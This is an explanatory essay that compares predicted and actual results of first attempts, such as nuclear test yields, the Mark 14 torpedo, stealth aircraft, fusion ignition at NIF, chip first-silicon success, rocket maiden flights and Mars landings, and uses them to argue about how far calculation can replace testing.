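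Genetic data gave researchers good reason to expect that blocking a protein called PCSK9 would reduce heart disease, but a trial was needed to find out by how much. A 2006 study found that people born with a faulty copy of the PCSK9 gene had 28% less LDL cholesterol and 88% less coronary heart disease. In a trial of 27,564 patients, a drug that blocks the protein lowered LDL by 59% but cut heart attacks, strokes and related events by only 15% over about two years. Part of the difference is that the patients were already ill and had lower LDL for two years instead of a lifetime.

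## What did nuclear tests reveal that calculation had missed?

Nuclear weapon designers, like the researchers who studied PCSK9, often predicted correctly that something would work, but not how well. Their work is a good test of calculation because they knew the main physical laws, had some of the best computers of their time, and tried to predict each test's *yield*, the energy it would release. Physicists express yield as the amount of TNT that would release the same energy, in kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons).

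The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. *Tickling the Sleeping Dragon's Tail* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2021) describes surprise as a persistent theme of that history and says that a new design typically needed about ten tests before it entered service.

### The betting before Trinity

The first nuclear explosion, a test called Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, the planners' best estimate six days earlier was a yield of 4,000 tons. They prepared for anything from 100 to 10,000 tons, with safety precautions for up to 20,000. The scientists also ran a betting pool, and their guesses varied even more:

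| Person | Guess (tons) |
|---|---|
| Robert Oppenheimer, director of Los Alamos | 200 |
| George Kistiakowsky, head of the explosives division | about 1,000 |
| James Conant, science administrator | 4,400 |
| Isidor Rabi, consultant | 18,000 |
| Edward Teller, physicist | about 45,000 |

*The Trinity Test* gives the measured yield as 21,000 tons of TNT, about four times what most people at Los Alamos had predicted. (A 2021 reanalysis raised the figure to about 25,000.) Conant mentions in *Notes on the “Trinity” Test Held at Alamogordo Bombing Range* that a few pessimists bet on zero in the pool on the yield. Rabi won the pool, but only because he arrived late and had to take one of the few numbers left.

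The betting pool is a poor measure of how good the theory was. Oppenheimer also bet ten dollars that the bomb would not work at all, and Kistiakowsky, a chemist, recalled in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* that he had no confidence in the physicists' calculations. The planners' estimate, which is better evidence, was too low by a factor of five. A chain reaction grows exponentially until the material flies apart, so a small error in the timing makes a large difference to the yield.

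The Trinity device still worked the first time. It only had to explode, and nobody needed to know its yield precisely. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima three weeks later used a different, untested design, and it also exploded.

### Would the air catch fire?

One prediction, that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, did have to be right before the Trinity test. In 1942 Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, which could release enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, worked on the problem and found this "incredibly unlikely", he recalled in an interview that Horgan published in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*.

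Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain how Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller dealt with this in a secret report completed in 1946. They based the chance of fusion on the size of the nuclei, which gave a high estimate, and allowed for the electrical repulsion between them. Then they compared how fast fusion would release energy at each temperature with how fast the hot air would lose energy as radiation. The loss was always greater, so the reaction would die out.

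The report's safety factor, the ratio of energy loss to energy gain, shrank as the temperature rose. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes the report's lowest figure, about 1.6, which applied at roughly 100 billion degrees. A nuclear explosion heats the surrounding air to only a few million degrees.

The calculation worked without the missing measurement because the question was much easier than predicting a yield. The physicists needed to know only which of two rates was larger, and they could choose their main doubtful assumption so that it overstated the danger. Even so, they wrote that the lack of experimental data made further work highly desirable. Concern returned as bombs grew larger, and in the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions. The results showed that nitrogen fuses less readily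 than the report had assumed. These measurements support the argument better than the Trinity test does, because the air would not have ignited at Trinity even if the physicists had been right only by luck.

### A reaction the designers overlooked

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the measured yield was 15 megatons, according to *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions*.

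The bomb's fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, and the designers had assumed that only the lighter one would contribute much. In the explosion the heavier one also reacted and greatly increased the yield. The designers hadn't noticed this reaction, so they had in effect assumed its strength was zero, whereas physicists had assumed that the unmeasured nitrogen reaction was about as strong as it could be.

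A better reasoner could probably have spotted the danger. Physicists had measured the masses of the nuclei, which showed that the reaction was possible. Calculating how often it would happen was much harder, because nobody had an accurate theory of the forces inside a nucleus. But a laboratory could have measured it with a beam of fast neutrons and a small sample of lithium, without exploding anything. Harold Agnew, a physicist who worked on the tests, later said that a group at Los Alamos had measured lithium's reactions but used a technique that missed this one. The designers needed either a better experiment or a reason to distrust the one they had.

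Bravo's designers also had reason to distrust their predictions in general. In June 1952, planners met to discuss evacuations for Ivy Mike, the first full test of a hydrogen bomb design. According to *Report of Evacuation Plans Conference*, the experts expected 4 to 5 megatons and called 10 the "reasonably possible maximum", but Mike yielded 10.4. A careful forecaster who knew this would have allowed for Bravo's yield to be much larger than predicted, even without knowing anything about lithium.

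Better safety margins would have mattered a great deal. Radioactive ash from Bravo fell on more than 80 people on Rongelap and the neighbouring atoll of Ailinginae, and many had radiation sickness by the time the Navy evacuated them about two days later. It also fell on the *Daigo Fukuryū Maru* (Lucky Dragon No. 5), a Japanese tuna boat. All 23 crew members became ill, and the chief radioman, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The unexpected yield was only part of the cause, because the commanders went ahead even though forecasters had reported hours before the test that the winds were becoming less favourable.

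### Tests that fell short

By contrast, the first two tests by the new weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, yielded less than the designers expected. The tests, Ruth and Ray, took place in Nevada in the spring of 1953. The designers expected Ruth to yield at least 1.5 kilotons, but it produced about 0.2 and left part of its steel tower standing. Ray also produced about 0.2 kilotons, less than half of what they expected.

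Both devices used an unusual uranium compound that Los Alamos had studied during the war and abandoned as inefficient. Livermore's scientists knew this history, which gave good reason for doubt, and they ran the tests partly to learn how the material behaved. The low yields embarrassed the laboratory, but they were also the kind of information the tests were meant to provide.

Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test, Castle Koon, came five weeks after Bravo. It was predicted to yield about 1 megaton but yielded 0.11, most of it from the first of the device's two stages. According to histories of the test, the first stage had disturbed the second too early. The physics was already known, so a more complete calculation might have revealed the fault in advance. But someone would have had to think of including the effect, and a system that could check thousands of possible interactions between parts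 would have an advantage in finding it. Much of the record is still secret, so it is hard to say how difficult the calculation would have been.

### Effects far from the explosion

A device can also perform as predicted and still affect its surroundings in unexpected ways. In 1946 the United States set off a bomb of a familiar design underwater at Bikini. The explosion threw up a radioactive mist that contaminated a fleet of about 57 ships far more than planners had anticipated.

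In the Starfish Prime test on 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The yield was close to the design value, but the electromagnetic pulse was so much stronger than expected that it drove many of the measuring instruments off the scale. In Hawaii, about 1,450 kilometres away, the pulse put out about 300 streetlights, set off burglar alarms and damaged a telephone link.

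The electromagnetic pulse from the high-altitude tests of 1962 was less of a surprise than Frankel and colleagues suggest when they call the effect "hitherto unknown." Weaker pulses had made instruments fail during tests in the early 1950s, and British researchers called them radioflash. In 1958 the Soviet physicist Aleksandr Kompaneets published a theory of the effect that contained some errors.

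Theorists had missed the main cause of the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude explosions, which Conrad Longmire of Los Alamos worked out after the tests. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of molecules in the upper air. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths almost simultaneously, so together they give off an intense burst of radio waves. This physics was decades old, and of all the surprises in the testing record, this is probably the one a better theorist could most easily have predicted without an experiment. Predicting which streetlights would fail in Honolulu would have been harder, because that depended on the city's wiring and fuses.

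The explosion also filled part of near-Earth space with fast electrons, which damaged several satellites, including Ariel 1, a British-American satellite launched that April. Nicholas Christofilos, a physicist at Livermore, had predicted in the 1950s that the Earth's magnetic field would trap such electrons, and three small nuclear tests in 1958 had confirmed it. Scientists were therefore not surprised that a radiation belt formed, but when the US Air Force built a satellite in sixty days to monitor it, they found that the radiation was fading much more slowly than expected. The rate depended on conditions in space that satellites had been measuring for only about four years, so better reasoning alone might not have been enough to predict it.

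### Changes that looked harmless

The United States stopped nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, but engineers kept changing its weapons, relying on calculations and experiments without nuclear explosions. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) describes what engineers found when testing resumed.

In 1959, two accidents with conventional explosives killed six people at Los Alamos. The designers of a new warhead, the W52, had used one of these explosives and replaced it with a safer one. They were so confident in their calculations that they did not test the new version as soon as the testing moratorium ended, and it entered service in April 1962. When they did test it, it produced only a fraction of the expected yield. They redesigned it and tested it successfully within three months.

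A second problem affected seven designs that contained a radioactive component. Scientists could easily calculate how quickly the component decayed, but they underestimated how much the decay would affect performance. When they tested aged examples of two of the designs, both gave about half the expected yield.

Engineers also found faults without nuclear tests. When they inspected samples of the W47, a submarine missile warhead, they found that corrosion was jamming a safety mechanism and would have made many of the warheads duds. A better chemist might have predicted the corrosion, but opening a few warheads was a simpler way to find it.

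Designers in the early 1960s had slow computers, so their mistakes may be poor evidence of what simulation can do now. The W80, a later warhead for cruise missiles, is harder to dismiss. It had succeeded in nuclear tests, and its designers had found no sign of trouble in extensive modelling or in non-nuclear tests at low temperature. But in a nuclear test at low temperature just before deployment, the first stage produced too little energy to ignite the second. The designers changed the design and a repeat test succeeded. Yet in 1987 Miller and colleagues wrote that "even today we cannot simulate the failure" from first principles.

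The W80 is stronger evidence for the need to test than Bravo is, because the designers could not reproduce the failure by calculation even when they knew what had happened. Miller and colleagues explain that an error in simulating an early step makes every later step less accurate, and that no laboratory could create the same conditions to check the model. A designer at the time could have found the failure only by testing the weapon in the cold. The fastest supercomputers are now about a billion times as powerful as those of 1987, so it may now be possible to simulate the failure.

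Six members of Congress asked whether faults like these meant that nuclear testing had to continue, and received two answers from the Livermore laboratory. Ray Kidder, a physicist there, reviewed 14 weapon designs with faults. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), he concluded that this experience had "little if any relevance" to the reliability of the weapons then in service. He attributed the nine older cases to the rush before and during the moratorium, as Frankel and colleagues summarise, and the five later ones to a lack of rigorous tests of the finished weapons.

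Miller and colleagues, senior staff in Livermore's weapons programme, replied that no nuclear weapon is ever thoroughly tested, because testing it under every condition it might meet is impractical. They concluded that testing would remain necessary for the foreseeable future. Their laboratory had an interest in continued testing, but the W80 did fail its cold test.

The disagreement matters less to an inventor than it did to Congress, because Kidder was confident about weapons that had already been through nuclear tests and about copies of them. He blamed the faults on too little testing, which suggests that a new device built with no testing could have faults too.

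### How often were the predictions wrong?

Famous failures such as Castle Bravo are a biased sample, because tests that went as planned are less well known. It is fairer to count every result in a series. The table covers Ivy Mike and all six tests in the 1954 Castle series, using the central predictions given in published histories.

| Test | Predicted (megatons) | Measured (megatons) | Measured ÷ predicted |
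|---|---|---|---|
| Mike | 4–5 | 10.4 | 2.3 |
| Bravo | 6 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Romeo | 4 | 11 | 2.8 |
| Koon | 1 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| Union | 3–4 | 6.9 | 2.0 |
| Yankee | 8 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Nectar | 1.8 | 1.69 | 0.9 |

Only Nectar's yield came within 50% of its prediction. The mistake about lithium affected several of the tests, so the errors were not all independent, but it cannot explain the error for Mike, which used a different fuel. Six of the seven devices still exploded with a yield of more than a megaton, so the designers were much better at making a hydrogen bomb work than at predicting its yield.

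These were the first hydrogen bombs, and predictions later improved. No public comparison of predicted and measured yields appears to exist for the whole American programme. But even Miller and colleagues, who were arguing for more tests, acknowledge that designers usually predicted a new device's yield correctly the first time, though they give no figure.

They also found that about a third of the weapon designs that entered service after 1958 needed further nuclear tests to investigate or correct a problem, although some of these problems concerned safety and one weapon had a shortfall that its designers already knew about. Nuclear testing had revealed the problem in three quarters of the cases. When the military exposed its missile systems to radiation from underground nuclear explosions, every strategic system except the Minuteman II produced at least one unexpected result.

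Miller and colleagues offer two reasons why first tests went well. Experienced designers made or reviewed the predictions, and most new devices were cautious variations on proven ones, with generous margins. Surprises came later, when designers trimmed the margins, added safety features or tried the weapon in extreme conditions. The designers' experience and their knowledge of how much margin to leave both came from earlier nuclear tests. Most of those results are still secret, so a machine with access only to the published literature would have less information than the designers did.

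## Have weapons worked without a full test?

The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 used a different design from the Trinity device, and that design had never had a full test. Its designers still predicted the yield to within a factor of two, which the National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* (2009) calls remarkable.

The Los Alamos scientists' confidence in Little Boy came largely from experiments. As Carr (2020) explains in *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, they had rigorously tested every component and shown in the laboratory that an explosive chain reaction was possible. Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, calls the bomb's success "a mathematical certainty", but that judgement is made with hindsight, and parts that work separately can still fail together. Still, the scientists based their calculation on good measurements, and they only needed to establish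 that the bomb would explode.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* points out that the designers also had no uranium to spare for a test. The plutonium bomb was more complicated, and the National Park Service's *Developing the Atomic Weapons* says that officials were not certain it would work. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the Trinity test, wrote that nobody wanted the first trial to be over enemy territory, where the enemy might recover the plutonium if the bomb failed. The plutonium bomb also worked the first time, but its designers could not have known beforehand that it would.

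### A torpedo with three faults

The Mark 14 torpedo, which American submarines carried into the Second World War, relied on much older science than the atomic bomb but was far less dependable. Its magnetic exploder was supposed to detect a ship's magnetic field and detonate underneath the hull. According to WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*, the Navy fired two torpedoes fitted with an early version at an old submarine in May 1926. One blew the submarine in two, and the other passed underneath without exploding. The Navy held no other live-fire tests of magnetic exploders before the war.

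The Mark 14 torpedo had three faults, and each one hid the next. It ran about ten feet too deep, so many torpedoes passed harmlessly under their targets. Submariners proved this in June 1942 by firing torpedoes through a fishing net and measuring the height of the holes. Once crews corrected the depth, they noticed that the magnetic exploder often went off too early. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood collected evidence from submarine captains and from decoded Japanese messages, and the order to switch off the exploders came on 24 June 1943, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-008-3*.

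The remaining problem was the contact exploder, which was supposed to go off when the torpedo hit a ship. In July 1943 the submarine *Tinosa* fired eleven duds under nearly perfect conditions, according to Defense Media Network. Lockwood had crews fire torpedoes at an undersea cliff and drop others from a height. These tests showed that the exploder failed most often when a torpedo hit squarely, which was the hit captains had been trying hardest to get. The Navy had a working version by about October, 22 months after the United States entered the war.

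A good engineer could have suspected all three faults in advance. Physicists had known since the eighteenth century that water pressure changes along a moving body, an effect that misled the torpedo's depth gauge. They also knew that the Earth's magnetic field varies from place to place. The Navy had studied this variation with trial shots near the equator, but those torpedoes carried no live warheads, and its only live firings of the magnetic exploder were off Rhode Island. The contact exploder came from slower torpedoes, which hit with less force. A superintelligence would probably have listed all of this as things to check, along with many suspicions that turned out to be groundless. The quickest way to tell the real faults from the groundless suspicions would still have been to fire torpedoes through a fishing net and at a cliff.

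### An aircraft shaped by calculation

Stealth aircraft are a better example of what calculation can do. An aircraft's *radar cross-section* measures how strong a radar echo it returns. The laws governing this echo date from the 1860s and are exact for all practical purposes, but in the early 1970s nobody could apply them to the shape of a whole aircraft. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published a method for calculating how waves scatter from edges. Denys Overholser, an engineer at Lockheed, used it in a program that added up the echoes from an aircraft's surfaces and edges.

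Aeronautics Magazine's *How Lockheed's Skunk Works Built the World's First Stealth Aircraft* explains that Lockheed built the aircraft out of flat panels because the computers of the time could not handle complicated curves. Like Drexler with his diamond rods, Lockheed chose what was easy to calculate. Sandboxx (2022) cautions against giving Ufimtsev too much credit, because American companies were working on stealthy aircraft before his book came out. Boeing, for example, shaped one of its designs by testing it in front of radars and reshaping it. Lockheed's program replaced much of that trial and error.

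Lockheed still checked the result by putting a model on a pole in front of a radar, but the pole reflected more than the model did. The equipment couldn't measure a reflection as small as the one Lockheed had calculated, so its engineers had to design a stealthier pole first. Lockheed and its competitor Northrop split the bill of half a million dollars.

The demonstrator, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977. Aronstein's *The Development and Application of Aircraft Radar Cross Section Prediction Methodology* describes it as the first manned aircraft whose radar echo was small enough to make a tactical difference. But the computer program predicted only the echo. Both prototypes later crashed, one after a hard landing damaged its landing gear and the other after an engine fire. Ben Rich, who ran Lockheed's advanced projects division, recalled that the aircraft once showed up brightly on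 radar because three screws were not quite tight. The computer program had assumed a perfectly smooth panel. Lockheed could learn from the two demonstrators before it built the F-117A, the stealth aircraft that entered service.

### Warheads since 1992

The United States set off its last nuclear test explosion in September 1992 and has since relied on calculation and smaller experiments. George Miller, who led the 1987 report to Congress on stockpile reliability and later directed the Livermore laboratory, told Congress in March 1992 that the country was not ready for much tighter limits on testing. He now takes the opposite view, concluding in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (Miller, 2025) that nuclear tests are not currently needed to keep high confidence in the warheads.

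The method relies on computer codes that simulate an exploding warhead. The codes contain adjustable numbers for processes that nobody has an adequate theory of, so their results are not first-principles predictions. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Weapons Design* (2013) calls these numbers "knobs". Designers set them so that the output matches experimental data, including results from more than a thousand past nuclear tests. They also take sample warheads apart to look for ageing, measure how old materials behave, and run *subcritical* experiments, which use plutonium but cannot start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Every year the directors of three laboratories and a senior military commander each report on whether a nuclear test has become necessary.

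When weapons were still being tested, designers often needed different code settings for different tests of the same family of designs. Miller writes that today's codes, running on computers ten million times as powerful as those of thirty years ago, can match the test results for whole categories of warheads, often without much adjustment. Many of the old anomalies now have explanations, but no single version of the codes can yet reproduce the entire test record.

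Researchers have also got new information out of old tests. In the 1960s, Livermore's simulations began to suggest that nuclear tests violated the conservation of energy, which meant the simulations were flawed. Researchers took about five decades to explain the problem, using better theory, better codes and laboratory experiments, but no new nuclear tests.

A full test was always a poor way to find out why a weapon worked, because very little information gets out of an exploding device. Designers could infer the yield and a few other broad features but had to work out the details by simulation. Michael Hanache, a scientist at the Nevada National Security Site, says that a single subcritical experiment now provides far more data than a full-scale test did. But these experiments measure materials and parts, while a full test can also reveal a problem that arises only when all the parts operate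 together.

Critics of the programme think this matters a great deal. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* argues that without nuclear tests, the country may not know about faults that inspections have missed. In 2025, the defence analyst Mark Schneider compared the programme to putting aircraft into service without flying them first. Miller replied that almost all modern aircraft fly as designed the first time, and repeated his 1987 point that no warhead was ever thoroughly tested. He thinks overconfidence is the main risk for the laboratories, but that a few demonstration tests could make it worse because they would probably succeed.

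The argument became more urgent in October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing warheads, and that it was unclear whether the order meant explosions or missile flights. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes specialists who warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up with what it had learned. In January 2026 Brandon Williams, head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), left the decision to the president, as *NNSA's Williams* (Salem, 2026) reports.

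Work on alternatives to explosive tests has continued. In September 2026 a startup was building a fusion plant in Albuquerque that would expose weapon parts to some of the stresses of a nuclear blast (nuclear-news, *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal*, 2026). On 30 September the NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects this to allegations that China is secretly carrying out such tests. By October the US administration was seeking visits to Chinese nuclear sites in return for access to American ones (Atwood and Winkie, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, 2026).

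The 34 years without a test cannot show whether the codes are right about the warheads, because nobody has set one off since 1992 and compared the result with the codes' forecast.

### A forecast that could be checked

The National Ignition Facility at Livermore does allow that comparison at a very small scale. It fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser, and the resulting X-rays crush a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until the atoms fuse. *Ignition* means that fusion releases more energy than the lasers delivered. The physics and the simulation methods both overlap with those of nuclear weapons.

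The first forecasts were badly wrong. Science News' *Ignition Failed* reports that simulations had shown the fuel releasing up to 100 times the energy of the lasers, and that in 2009 officials promised ignition by 30 September 2012. When experiments began in 2010, researchers found their simulations "alarmingly off", according to Physics Today's *NIF quest hobbled from the start* (2016). By 2016 government reviewers were asking whether the facility would ever achieve ignition in its current form, AIP reported.

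An analysis of one 2012 shot shows where some of the error came from. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) include it in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion*:

| Version of the 2012 shot | Neutrons produced |
|---|---|
| Simulation of a perfect implosion | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Simulation with only the supporting membrane added | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ |
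| Three-dimensional simulation with all the known flaws | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Actual shot | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ |

The membrane was a very thin film that held the capsule in place, and on its own it reduced the simulated output by a factor of 15. With all the known flaws included, the simulation came within about 50% of the measurement. So the code contained much of the right physics, but a simulation of a perfect implosion left out flaws that greatly reduced the output. A more careful designer might have included them from the start, but the researchers ran the detailed simulation after the shot, when they could use measurements to decide which flaws to examine.

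A National Academies review adds that designers must check that their equations are accurate in the range they are exploring, and says this step may well have been incomplete at the facility. The team spent the next decade firing shots, measuring the results and correcting the models. It needed about a hundred attempts, at roughly ten full-scale shots a year.

In August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules from 1.9 megajoules of laser energy, by far the best result until then. Attempts to repeat it fell short because small defects in the capsule or differences in the laser pulse greatly changed the output. From these results, Kustowski and colleagues worked out which combinations of flaws would explain each shot, and so learned how much the flaws typically varied. A neural network trained on about 30,000 simulations did most of the calculation. They then calculated how a new design, with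 a slightly thicker capsule and a stronger laser pulse, would perform under the same range of flaws.

A few days before the shot, the model predicted a 50.2% chance of ignition for the new design, compared with 17.3% for the 2021 design, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*. On 5 December 2022, ten years after the original deadline, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules.

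The reported probability has risen since the experiment. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) puts the chance of ignition at more than 70% and describes this as a prediction made before the experiment. But Kelli Humbird, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo (*Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*) that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50% to 70%. News reports from December 2022, such as FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*, also give a chance of just over 50%. The forecast should therefore be judged by the lower figure, and a 50% forecast would have looked just as good if the experiment had failed.

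The team's prediction of how much energy the fuel would release is stronger evidence. It expected two to three times the 2021 record, and the shot produced 2.3 times. Humbird said at the time that one good prediction does not validate a model, but Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots of the same design also agreed with the model's forecasts. Los Alamos achieved ignition in 2025 with a modified target that had windows for measuring instruments, which was a further check on the simulations (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

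Miller is right that ignition vindicates the approach used for warheads, but only the version in which researchers had many recent shots of a similar design to learn from. When the same laboratory relied on simulations without such shots, it missed its deadline by a decade.

### How close is close enough?

The W93, a planned warhead for submarine missiles, will be the next test of how far simulation codes can replace explosive tests. Energy Department officials told Congress that it is "based on existing designs" and will need no explosive testing, according to The Washington Times (2024). Williams (2026) expects production to begin in the mid-2030s. Engineers are still doing plenty of other experiments. About two years before the warhead's first scheduled flight test, they flew a rocket to measure the vibrations and air loads that its parts will have to withstand, according to Exchange Monitor's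 *Sandia sounding rocket test yields data for W93 warhead development*.

The National Academies concluded in 2009 that a new warhead could in principle enter service without a nuclear test if it was "close" enough to tested designs, preferably between two of them instead of beyond them. They also recommended that designers compare each margin with its uncertainty. Suppose a part has to deliver 100 units of energy, and the designers expect it to deliver 130, give or take 10. The margin is the extra 30 units and the uncertainty is 10, so the ratio is 3, about the minimum the Academies recommended.

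This is a sensible rule, but designers can apply it only to uncertainties they know about. Castle Bravo's designers, for example, overlooked the lithium reaction, so their estimate of the uncertainty did not include it. According to the review, the laboratories also have no agreed way to measure how close two designs are. A small change can matter more than a large one if it moves the design towards a "cliff", where performance suddenly collapses. The 2021 fusion design was near a cliff, which is why apparently identical shots gave such different results.

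An episode from Miller's career shows that predictions can fail when a design goes beyond its designers' tools. In 1974 Livermore tested part of a new bomb that used concepts its design tools could not yet handle, and it did not perform as expected. Miller took over the design group, which produced a different design and tested it about four months later. That design worked as predicted. The group had many of the same people and computers both times, but the second time its tools suited the design.

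A weapon can be very different from any tested device and still be made of tested parts. The Hiroshima bomb was the first of its kind, but its designers had measured how its components behaved. Have Blue looked like no earlier aircraft, but its radar echo followed exact laws that its designers could apply panel by panel. The Mark 14 looked like an ordinary torpedo, but its designers had hardly any evidence of how its new exploder would behave in a live attack. An inventor who wants to do without a full test should therefore combine well-measured parts in ways that are easy to calculate. This approach allows new devices, but not ones whose advantage depends on something nobody has measured.

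## How often does a new design work the first time it is built?

Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* found that only 5% of respondents in an industry survey reported success with the first chips made to a new design, down from 14.4% in 2024. Computer chips ought to be good candidates for first-attempt success, because their makers have measured the transistors thoroughly, the logic follows exact rules, and engineers spend about half of a project's time checking the design, much of it by simulation.

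Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that the survey covered 320 people who work on such chips, so 5% is about 16 people. Siemens also sells software for checking chip designs, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* puts the historical rate at around 30%, but the survey's organisers changed how they recruited participants in 2024, which makes the long-term decline less certain.

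The first version of a chip can mostly work and still count as a failure because it needs a correction before production. *Semiconductor Engineering* reports that some large manufacturers plan for as many as four corrected versions. A company that can make a second version has less reason to perfect the first, so an inventor with only one attempt would presumably check the design more and do better than 5%.

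Many of the faults arise between parts. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes how a product can fail even when every block of its chip has passed its own tests and the software has started up on an emulated version, because "separately verified assumptions meet" in the finished system. Well-measured parts are therefore not enough to ensure that a design works. But these failures can occur without any unknown physics, and a designer who made fewer mistakes and checked more combinations would avoid many of them, so greater intelligence should help a great deal.

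### First flights of rockets

Seradata's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* (2025) counts 18 failures in 40 first flights of new rockets since 2010. Seven of 26 second flights failed, as did one of 18 third flights. The failure rate falls partly because engineers fix what went wrong, and partly because some designs that failed on their first flight never flew again.

The German rocket Spectrum lost control on its first flight in March 2025 and fell into the sea. Its maker's chief executive called the flight a great success because it had lasted about 30 seconds. That is reasonable for a company that treats the flight as an experiment, but an inventor who needed the first rocket to work would have failed. Space Daily's *Europe has launched satellites aboard its own rockets for decades* (2026) reports that Spectrum reached orbit on its second flight, 17 months after the first.

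Seradata's failure rate is close to the one in The Space Review's 2006 count of earlier rocket families, whose first orbital attempts resulted in 25 successes, two partial successes and 21 failures. Designers since 2010 have had far better computers, but many work for new companies, and experience makes a large difference.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) compared new and experienced developers in the FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005). Later draft guidance, the FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, divides new developers into groups by whether they had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, looked only at experienced American developers and counted heavily modified rockets as new ones. All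 three looked at first and second flights:

| Developers | Failures | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier success | 8 of 11 | 73% | FAA, 2005 |
| Experienced | 5 of 18 | 28% | FAA, 2005 |
| New | 19 of 67 | 28% | FAA, draft |
| New, riskiest group | 10 of 14 | 71% | FAA, draft |
| Experienced, including modified rockets | 15 of 151 | 10% | Cross and Vesely |

The sources use different definitions, so comparisons are safest within one source. Some developers failed several times as often as others under the same laws of physics, so most early failures are avoidable. But the experienced teams had learned how to avoid them partly from earlier flights, and many of their rockets reused parts that had already flown.

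Rocket engineers also calculate the risk of failure, and Cross and Vesely found that these calculations had usually been too optimistic about early flights. The models typically describe a mature rocket, so they leave out or underestimate design errors that only testing and flying would reveal. Cross and Vesely estimated from the flight record that a hypothetical new rocket has a 13% chance of failing on its first flight. The estimate fell to 9% if the rocket used boosters and upper-stage engines that had already flown on other rockets.

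### Landing on Mars

In 2012 NASA landed the Curiosity rover on Mars with a system nobody had used before, and it worked on the first attempt. A hovering platform with rocket engines lowered the rover to the ground on cables. NASA could not rehearse the complete landing on Earth, where gravity is more than twice as strong and the air is far denser.

NASA had tested almost every part of the landing, but not the whole sequence. Engineers opened the parachute in a wind tunnel, flew the radar on a helicopter and a jet, and fired the engines on test stands. The shape of the capsule and the type of parachute came from the Viking landers of 1976. The designers also left margins for error. They didn't have to predict the wind exactly, because the radar kept measuring height and speed while a computer adjusted the engines.

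Nine of the ten landers that NASA sent to Mars between 1976 and 2021 arrived safely. By a rough count, they used four landing systems, three of which worked the first time. The one failure, Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably switched off its engines about 40 metres up because the jolt of its legs unfolding triggered the sensors meant to detect the ground. The legs and sensors each worked, but as with many chips, the fault was in how they affected each other. A thorough ground test of the two together could have revealed it.

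Feedback can fail too. In 2016 a motion sensor on Europe's Schiaparelli lander gave its maximum reading for about a second, and the computer calculated that the lander was already below the surface. The computer then released the parachute early, and the lander crashed.

### Twenty assumptions and three hundred attempts

Suppose a new device works only if twenty assumptions are all correct, and the designer is 95% sure of each. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 99% each, it is 82%. To be 95% sure that the device will work, the designer would have to be 99.7% sure of each assumption.

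A little testing greatly improves these odds. Suppose each assumption concerns a separate part, and the designer can test each part and, if it fails, try once more with the same 95% chance of success. The retry cuts each part's chance of failure from 5% to 0.25% (0.05²), the same improvement as making each prediction twenty times less likely to be wrong. The chance that all twenty parts work is then 95%.

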